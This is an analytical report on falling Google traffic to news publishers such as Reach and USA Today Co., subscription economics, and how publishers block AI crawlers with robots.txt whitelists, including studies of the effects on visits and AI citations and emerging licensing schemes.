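Piers North, Reach's chief executive, told investors that Discover had started to favour video and posts by ordinary users. In this respect Discover is more like Facebook's feed than a search engine. VideoWeek (2026) quotes North as saying that "the buzz has been around Search", but he named Discover as the main cause of Reach's losses. If he is right, most of the fall had little to do with AI summaries.

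The effect on Reach's income was slow to appear. Digital revenue fell by only 0.9% in 2025, to £128.9 million, but by 7.8% in the last quarter. Profit rose by 2% to £104.7 million while total revenue fell by 4%, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*.

The first half of 2026 was worse for Reach. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge* that visits from Google fell by 55% from a year earlier and the company's website audience fell by 40%. Digital revenue fell by only 11% because revenue per thousand page views rose by 49%. If both revenue figures cover the same income, they imply that page views fell by about 40% (0.89 ÷ 1.49 = 0.60).

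Reach presents the higher revenue per page as a sign that its new strategy is working. Some of the rise may have come from losing many visits that earned very little, which raises the average. Income from social media also limited the fall in revenue, and people who watch a Reach video on Facebook add to revenue without opening a page on Reach's sites.

Reach had long relied on volume and gave some reporters page-view targets. It now wants fewer and more original articles, more video and more subscriptions. In September 2026 it proposed to cut another 160 editorial jobs and close the websites Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*). Its main measure of success will be "active engaged time". The cuts can't all be due to Google, because Reach also depends on print, and it sold 23% fewer newspapers in the first half of the year.

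### How many people pay

Subscriptions can make a publisher less dependent on page views, but only 17% of people pay for online news in the 20 countries where the Reuters Institute tracks payment. The share is 40% in Norway, 32% in Sweden and 10% in Britain, and in most of the other countries it is between 10% and 20%.

These figures overstate how many people buy a subscription for themselves. The Institute also counts people who get access bundled with another product, such as a broadband contract, and people whose access someone else pays for. This last group makes up a larger share of payers in Norway than anywhere else. In Britain, 66% of those who pay have an ongoing subscription or membership, which is less than 7% of all respondents.

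Of those who pay for news, 56% pay a traditional news organisation. Around half of payers in South Korea and Hong Kong pay for a service that collects news from several publishers, and 29% of Canadian payers support an individual writer or commentator.

Ireland is a hopeful case for publishers. The share of people there who pay for news has risen by 10 percentage points since 2020 to more than 20%, although they can read the websites of two public broadcasters, RTÉ and the BBC, for free. All four main Irish quality newspapers introduced paid access over the past decade. Payment can evidently grow even where free news is available, though Ireland's experience alone can't show whether introducing paid access in a similar way would work in Britain.

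#### Why payment can hold steady while visits fall

Fewer visits mean fewer possible subscribers, but subscriber numbers can take a long time to reflect this. Suppose a newspaper has 2,000 subscribers, 5% of whom cancel each month, and gets 100,000 visitors a month from search, 100 of whom subscribe. It gains and loses 100 subscribers a month, so the total stays the same. If a third of the visitors disappear, it gains only about 67 a month. It will still have about 1,700 subscribers after a year, but the total will eventually settle near 1,330, a third below where it started.

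This invented example assumes that the lost visitors were as likely to subscribe as the others. The Institute thinks they were probably less likely, since occasional readers seldom become subscribers. Axios argues that people who search are more valuable than those who come across a link on X or Facebook, because they want something specific. Both could be true. A newspaper might then lose few subscriptions if it lost Discover's passing readers, but many if it lost people who searched for its investigation.

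### More money from fewer subscribers

With fewer new readers to persuade, some publishers have tried to earn more from existing subscribers. USA Today Co., which owns *USA Today* and many local newspapers, lost 30% of its subscribers in 2025, while revenue per subscriber rose by 27%. If both figures applied to the same subscribers, subscription revenue would have fallen by about 11% (0.70 × 1.27 = 0.89).

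USA TODAY Co's revenue from digital-only subscriptions rose by 6.2% to $45.9 million in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *USA TODAY Co makes more money from AI than ads*. The company had 1.46 million of these subscriptions at the end of March, 24% fewer than a year earlier, but each brought in $10.30 a month, 42.7% more.

Much of the loss was deliberate, because the company ended heavy discounts and its managers accepted that fewer people would subscribe, according to Subscription Insider's *USA TODAY Co. Reports FY 2025 Results and 2026 Outlook*. We therefore can't tell from its accounts how many subscribers it lost because of Google. The accounts do show that a publisher can lose nearly a quarter of its subscriptions and earn more from the rest, at least for a time. But it can't keep raising the price indefinitely without new subscribers to replace those who leave.

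Digital subscriptions are also a small part of USA TODAY Co.'s business. The company reported total revenue of $585 million for the last quarter of 2025, down 5.8% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $30.1 million. Digital-only subscriptions brought in $45.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, equal to about 8% of the previous quarter's total revenue.

The *New York Times* has raised the value of its subscriptions by selling news together with puzzles, recipes and other products. The share of its subscribers who pay only for news fell from 17% to 12% in 2025. The bundle gives people more reasons to stay subscribed, but few publishers can afford a successful games business.

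Smaller publishers can still find people willing to pay for reporting alone. The Mill Media runs local news titles in six British cities and has around 13,000 paying subscribers. It needs far fewer readers than Reach, which had built its websites around advertising. Reach had 40,000 online subscriptions across 15 brands in July 2026, but they were only a small source of income.

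## Counts of news sites that block AI crawlers

Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 10 June 2026) covers two publishers, Reuters and Time, which had begun to block every AI crawler except those on an approved list.

The article relies mainly on Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* and gives no count of its own. In the Digiday piece, executives explained why both publishers switched to whitelists in May. Digiday named two earlier cases, The Atlantic at the end of 2025 and the magazine publisher People Inc. at the start of 2026, so the evidence for a trend was four publishers in about six months. Southern also cited a finding that 79% of top news publishers block at least one AI training crawler, which is a much weaker form of blocking than a whitelist.

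More publishers have since switched to blocking by default, or turned out to have done so already. Dow Jones switched in May for *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). Deck also cites Known Agents, a company that tracks crawlers and sells tools to control them, which found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites, or around 20, block crawlers by default. At least six of these sites belong to British and Australian newspapers owned by News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company, so the count reflects fewer than 20 separate decisions.

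### How robots.txt works

Suppose that an invented newspaper, the *Harbour Gazette*, wants to keep out two crawlers that collect training data: OpenAI's GPTBot, and CCBot, which belongs to the non-profit web archive Common Crawl. It can name them in its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. All other crawlers may fetch everything, because no rule covers them. That includes any new crawler an AI company launches, until someone at the *Gazette* learns of it and adds its name.

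To block by default, the *Gazette* would name the crawlers it accepts:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Bingbot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name, including any created later. The general refusal therefore applies to all crawlers except Google's and Bing's search crawlers, which follow the rule that names them.

People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 user agents, the names programs use to identify themselves, to blocking more than 30,000 when it moved to an approved list. Few publishers could keep up with that many by hand. The median newspaper site names 15 crawlers, according to *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related crawlers, but most of those are probably small, and a short list that includes the largest AI companies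 may still cover much of the traffic.

### Training, search and live requests

Search Engine Journal explains that AI companies use different crawlers for different purposes, and that blocking one does not block the others. OpenAI has a crawler for each purpose.

| Purpose | OpenAI's crawler | What it does | What a publisher gives up by refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | Collects text for training future models | A place in the training data |
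| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Helps build the index that ChatGPT searches | Some chance of appearing as a source |
| Live request | ChatGPT-User | Fetches a page to answer a user's question | Some chance of a citation and a visit |

A newspaper that objects to unpaid training but wants readers from ChatGPT could block GPTBot and allow ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, and some do. In Zyte's survey of 100 newspaper sites, 51% blocked GPTBot, 34% ChatGPT-User and 25% OAI-SearchBot.

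Google gives publishers less choice. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers can block Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their work out of the Gemini chatbot, but this does not keep it out of AI Overviews. To stay out of AI Overviews, a publisher would have to block Googlebot, the crawler for ordinary search, and disappear from Google's results. Robots.txt is therefore least useful against AI Overviews, the AI product for which there is the best evidence of reduced visits to websites.

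Britain now requires Google to let sites opt out of AI features in search. Digiday reports that publishers call the right barely usable because Google has been slow to supply the data they need to judge what they would lose by opting out.

### Requests and enforcement

Robots.txt is only a request, so crawlers often ignore it. A report by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, found that 30% of AI scraping in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday.

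Some publishers therefore also block crawlers at the server or network, which refuses to send the page. People Inc. does this by default, and Reuters is working on it. Smaller newsrooms can do it too. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) recounts how Bay City News, which covers the San Francisco area, found that crawlers ignored its file and then found a way to block them. Cloudflare, a company that hosts about a fifth of the web, has changed its default so that site owners must choose to allow AI crawlers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*.

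Researchers who count robots.txt rules can't tell from them whether a site actually blocks a crawler, because it may block GPTBot at the network without a rule in the file, or have a strict rule and no means of enforcing it. Zyte found specialised anti-bot software on only 8% of newspaper sites, although 64% refused AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Some sites may also fail to refuse a crawler they mean to refuse because of mistakes in the file. Anthony Katsur, who runs IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, said it had found many typing errors and wrong settings in publishers' files.

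### What the counts measure

The 79% figure comes from BuzzStream, a digital public relations company. According to its *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, the company listed the 50 most visited news sites in each of Britain and the United States, removed duplicates, and counted the sites that refused at least one of six training crawlers. Tobitt reports that 71% refused crawlers for search or live requests.

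The Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023 for its older count, *How many news websites block AI crawlers*.

| Source and date | Sites | What counts as blocking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, end of 2023 | Top 15 in each of ten countries | Refusing OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| Tobitt, February 2024 | 106 biggest in Britain and the United States | Refusing at least one AI crawler | 58% |
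| Tobitt, January 2026 | Almost 100 biggest in the same countries | Refusing at least one of six training crawlers | 79% |
| Zyte, 2026 | 100 newspaper sites | Refusing any AI crawler by name | 64% |
| Zyte, 2026 | The same 100 | Refusing GPTBot | 51% |
| Zyte, 2026 | The same 100 | Closing the whole site to all crawlers | 3% |
| Deck, November 2026 | 1,000 English-language publishers' sites | Refusing every crawler not on an approved list | 2% |

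The 79% and 2% figures differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of blocking. The choice of sites also matters, because the most visited ones block more. Quoting 79% as the share of news sites that block by default overstates that share about fortyfold.

In Zyte's survey, 86% of newspaper sites have a general rule for all crawlers that closes at least part of the site, which Zyte calls a "default-restrict posture". These rules usually cover only areas such as internal search pages or login forms, which publishers were keeping out of search engines long before ChatGPT. The 3% of sites that close everything are closer to what people mean by blocking by default. That figure may miss some sites, because Zyte might have classified a file with a list of exceptions as one with mixed rules.

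The rise from 58% to 79% in two years suggests that more news sites now block at least one AI crawler, although the two counts did not cover exactly the same sites and crawlers. In the United States, most of the growth seems to have come by the end of 2023, when the Reuters Institute found 79% of top sites blocking OpenAI's crawlers. About two years later, BuzzStream found 81% blocking a training crawler. Mexico and Poland were each at 20% in the first count, so an international average depends heavily on which countries it includes.

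A site that starts blocking crawlers by default may still admit more AI crawlers than before. *The Wall Street Journal* refused all 11 AI crawlers in BuzzStream's count. It now blocks any crawler that isn't on its approved list, but that list includes more than 60 programs, three of them from OpenAI. OpenAI pays the *Journal*'s owner, News Corp, under a licensing deal worth over $250 million.

### How one counting choice changed a result

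AnswerIndex, a project that measures how websites treat AI crawlers, checked the 10,000 most popular websites, not just news sites, on 25 November 2026. It first reported that 25.2% of them blocked GPTBot. Four days later, it corrected the figure to 16.8% without collecting new data (*llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index*, 2026).

The difference comes from 715 sites that blocked AnswerIndex's program from reading their robots.txt file. AnswerIndex had counted them as refusing every crawler. But under the technical standard, a crawler that gets this response may treat the site as having no rules, so AnswerIndex removed the 715 from both the count of blocking sites and the total.

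| | Sites counted | Sites refusing GPTBot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 7,083 | about 1,785 | 25.2% |
| Corrected version | 6,368 | about 1,070 | 16.8% |

The numbers in the middle column follow from the percentages, and they differ by exactly 715. The same change cut the figure for OAI-SearchBot from 16.2% to 6.7%. A fixed number of wrongly counted sites inflates a crawler's share more when fewer sites block that crawler by name.

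The correction is right for a count of written rules, but it may understate how many sites are closed in practice, because a server that refuses to give an unfamiliar program a public text file may well refuse to give it articles too. News Corp's Australian site news.com.au and the French business newspaper *Les Echos* moved into this group in the six days before the count.

AnswerIndex's 16.8% covers shops, banks and games as well as news, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for publishers. News sites block much more than most others. In Zyte's survey, 64% of newspapers refused AI crawlers, against 6% of advertising and marketing sites. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that nearly four in ten of all the leading sites it checked were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. That is more than twice AnswerIndex's share for GPTBot, which shows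 how much the results depend on which sites are counted and how blocking is defined.

### Why publishers refuse

Publishers accepted search crawlers for decades because search engines sent them readers. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search at *The Telegraph*, told BuzzStream that publishers block AI crawlers because there is "almost no value exchange", as AI companies send few visitors and will not pay for the text they train their models on. Visits from Google are already falling, so publishers have less reason to give their work to another service that may answer readers' questions without sending them to the publishers' sites.

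Serving crawlers also costs money. Known Agents estimates that 34% of page views on more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites come from bots, and that 29% of those bots are related to AI. If AI-related bots visit as often as other bots, they account for about a tenth of all page views (0.34 × 0.29). Reuters told Digiday that the money saved by not serving bots could almost cover the price of the blocking software.

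Large publishers, though, block crawlers mainly to start a negotiation, because an AI company has little reason to pay for articles it can take for free. Nolly Evans of Dow Jones told Deck that the new rules show other companies they must negotiate for access. Reuters already has licences with Microsoft and Meta, and Alphonse Hardel, who leads its licensing business, said friction had helped bring companies to talks before. His account is not strong evidence that the strategy works, since the strategy is his own and the talks might have happened anyway. The approved list also serves as a public record of who has permission, which makes unauthorised scraping easier to identify.

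Reuters approves a crawler if it brings in payment or readers, keeps the site running or supports advertising. Deciding which crawlers qualify takes work. When People Inc. switched, it broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that its partners' systems check links before publishing.

Publishers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* have blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, because they feared that AI companies would scrape its copies. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the practice has spread among local newspapers. Historians lose a record of those papers, and researchers who study blocking lose the archived robots.txt files they use to learn when each site changed its rules.

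### Visits after blocking

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman tested whether blocking AI crawlers affected traffic at 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which began blocking them before May 2024. They compared the change in visits at each site that blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not. If visits fell by 10% at the blocking sites and 3% at the others, they would attribute roughly 7 percentage points of the fall to blocking.

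They used three sources of traffic data. The figures below convert their estimates for the first six weeks into percentages.

| Traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, all visits | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush, all visits | −7% | −14% to +1% |
| Comscore, a panel of American households | −6% | −14% to +2% |

Comscore's panel matters most because it records only human visits. Some of the loss in the other two sources could be lost crawler traffic, although both companies try to filter crawlers out. The Comscore estimate is about as large as the others, but it is also compatible with no effect. After about 20 weeks, the losses were no longer distinguishable from zero, and Zhao and Berman found no clear effect among smaller publishers.

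Zhao and Berman's checks make a coincidence less likely. Visits were not already falling faster at the sites that went on to block, and 19 of the 24 made no other change to robots.txt at the time. Zhao and Berman also assigned the blocking sites random blocking dates 50 times, and none of the results showed as large a fall.

It is still unclear how blocking could have reduced a newspaper's visits by 7% so quickly. Chatbots sent very few readers to publishers before May 2024, so lost referrals could explain little of the drop. Zhao and Berman think it more likely that chatbots mentioned the blocking sites less often, and that fewer people then thought to visit them. But a model trained before the block would have kept mentioning the newspaper, and only about 3% of people in the Reuters Institute's six-country survey used AI for news each week in 2024. Perhaps publishers also made changes in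 the same weeks, such as tightening their paywalls, that robots.txt does not record. The study gives large publishers a reason to watch their traffic after blocking, but the 7% figure is a poor forecast for 2026, when chatbots have many more users and Google has added its summaries.

*When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a theoretical model of how AI search affects the supply of content, simplifies the result to a claim that large publishers lose traffic by blocking. Reuters told Digiday that it had seen no decline, but that was only about a month after the change. It also still allowed search crawlers, so its experience is weak evidence about publishers that block more of them.

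#### Referrals from Perplexity

The evidence is much stronger for visits from AI services themselves. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) used monthly traffic estimates for thousands of news sites, 2,309 of which had blocked Perplexity by the end of 2025. Blocking cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46–48%. Three versions of the calculation gave similar results, and the sites' traffic showed no sign of falling before the block.

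A loss of that size from one service hardly affects a publisher's total, since all chatbots together supply less than 1% of publishers' referrals.

The lost visits seem to go to competitors. When the share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, a site's visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%, and the largest sites that remained open gained most. Each publisher that blocks therefore gives its rivals more reason to stay open, which is a problem for publishers who hope to bargain together. Katsur has suggested that publishers all block at once, even if only for 72 hours, to show their strength.

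### Citations in AI answers

A block would remove a publisher's new articles from AI answers if every AI company obeyed it. *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, BuzzStream's study of 4 million citations from ChatGPT and Google's AI products, reports that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations of the leading news sites went to sites that blocked its search or live-request crawlers. PPC Land states the conclusion in the title of its article, *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*.

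The result shows that ChatGPT can cite sites despite a rule in robots.txt. It doesn't show that blocking makes no difference, because BuzzStream has no figure for how often ChatGPT would have cited the same sites without the rules. If large, well-known sites would normally receive 90% of citations and most of them block, the 70% in the study could reflect a substantial drop. The sample is also smaller than it sounds. BuzzStream's table gives 3,932 citations as 69.9% of the total, which implies only about 5,600 ChatGPT citations of these news sites.

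BuzzStream also confuses two percentages. In its text, 70.6% is the share of sites blocking ChatGPT-User that are still cited in AI answers, but in a table it is the share of cited sites that block ChatGPT-User. If AI answers cited 40 of 50 blocking sites and 40 sites that did not block, the first figure would be 80% and the second 50%.

The effect of blocking differs between AI companies. Goodie's *AEO Research & Frameworks* found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited *The New York Times*, which blocks AI crawlers, and that Claude cited it once. Grok cited it 37,642 times and Perplexity 4,303 times. Goodie, which advises brands on how to appear in AI answers, concludes that blocking works on companies that comply. That may be true, but *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since 2023, and OpenAI could have left it out for legal reasons. A newspaper with no lawsuit might get a different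 result from blocking the same crawlers.

Columbia Journalism Review's earlier test, *We compared eight AI search engines*, also found that AI tools returned information from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. This does not necessarily mean that a crawler ignored the block, since the same news often appears on other sites.

Five Blocks, an online reputation management company, compared blocking rules at 44 news sites with the sites' visibility in eight AI services. Its founder, Sam Michelson, argues in Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* that the rules do not always have the effect publishers expect, and that they influence which other sources appear when a publisher's work is absent. His argument fits the contrast between Grok and ChatGPT. But with only 44 sites, and with publishers choosing their own rules, it is hard to separate the effect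 of a rule from that of a site's size, reputation or licensing deals.

#### Which sources remain

News sites that block AI crawlers are, on average, more reliable than those that don't. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (*Is Misinformation More Open?*, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that scores outlets for accuracy and political slant. Outlets in the top group for accuracy make up 55% of the sample but between 85% and 97% of the sites that block each AI service.

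So far the damage to users looks limited. The sites open to Perplexity became less accurate as a group as better outlets blocked it, but the accuracy of the sites it sent people to fell only slightly. Those sites still scored better than the ones people reached through ordinary search. Perplexity appears to favour the reliable sources that remain. If those blocked it too, it would have fewer good substitutes.

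### Licences and other ways to be paid

Most publishers that block would rather sell access than refuse it. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said AI companies could either pay for News Corp's journalism or face a lawsuit. A direct licence suits a publisher with a large archive and expensive lawyers, but AI companies may not reply to a local newspaper that seeks one.

Several schemes could make smaller deals practical. Cloudflare is testing "pay per crawl", which lets a publisher set a fee for access. The SPUR Coalition, a group of 36 organisations, is writing shared standards for licensing. IAB Tech Lab is developing a system that would give AI companies well-structured articles under controlled conditions. Google, Microsoft and Meta joined IAB Tech Lab's working group in October 2025, but by January Katsur had heard nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity.

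Some publishers are trying contracts instead. They add terms to their websites that permit crawling only for search, then bill any AI company that takes articles for another purpose, according to *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026). If the company doesn't pay, they plan to go to court. This lets a publisher claim money even when a crawler has ignored robots.txt, if a judge accepts that the company agreed to the terms.

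Southern doubts that blocking will help every publisher. Reuters had a news agency business and signed licences before it changed its rules. A small publisher that blocks crawlers risks losing visibility in AI answers, with no assurance that anyone will negotiate. He also found that the money available from AI licensing was small compared with what publishers have traditionally earned from search.
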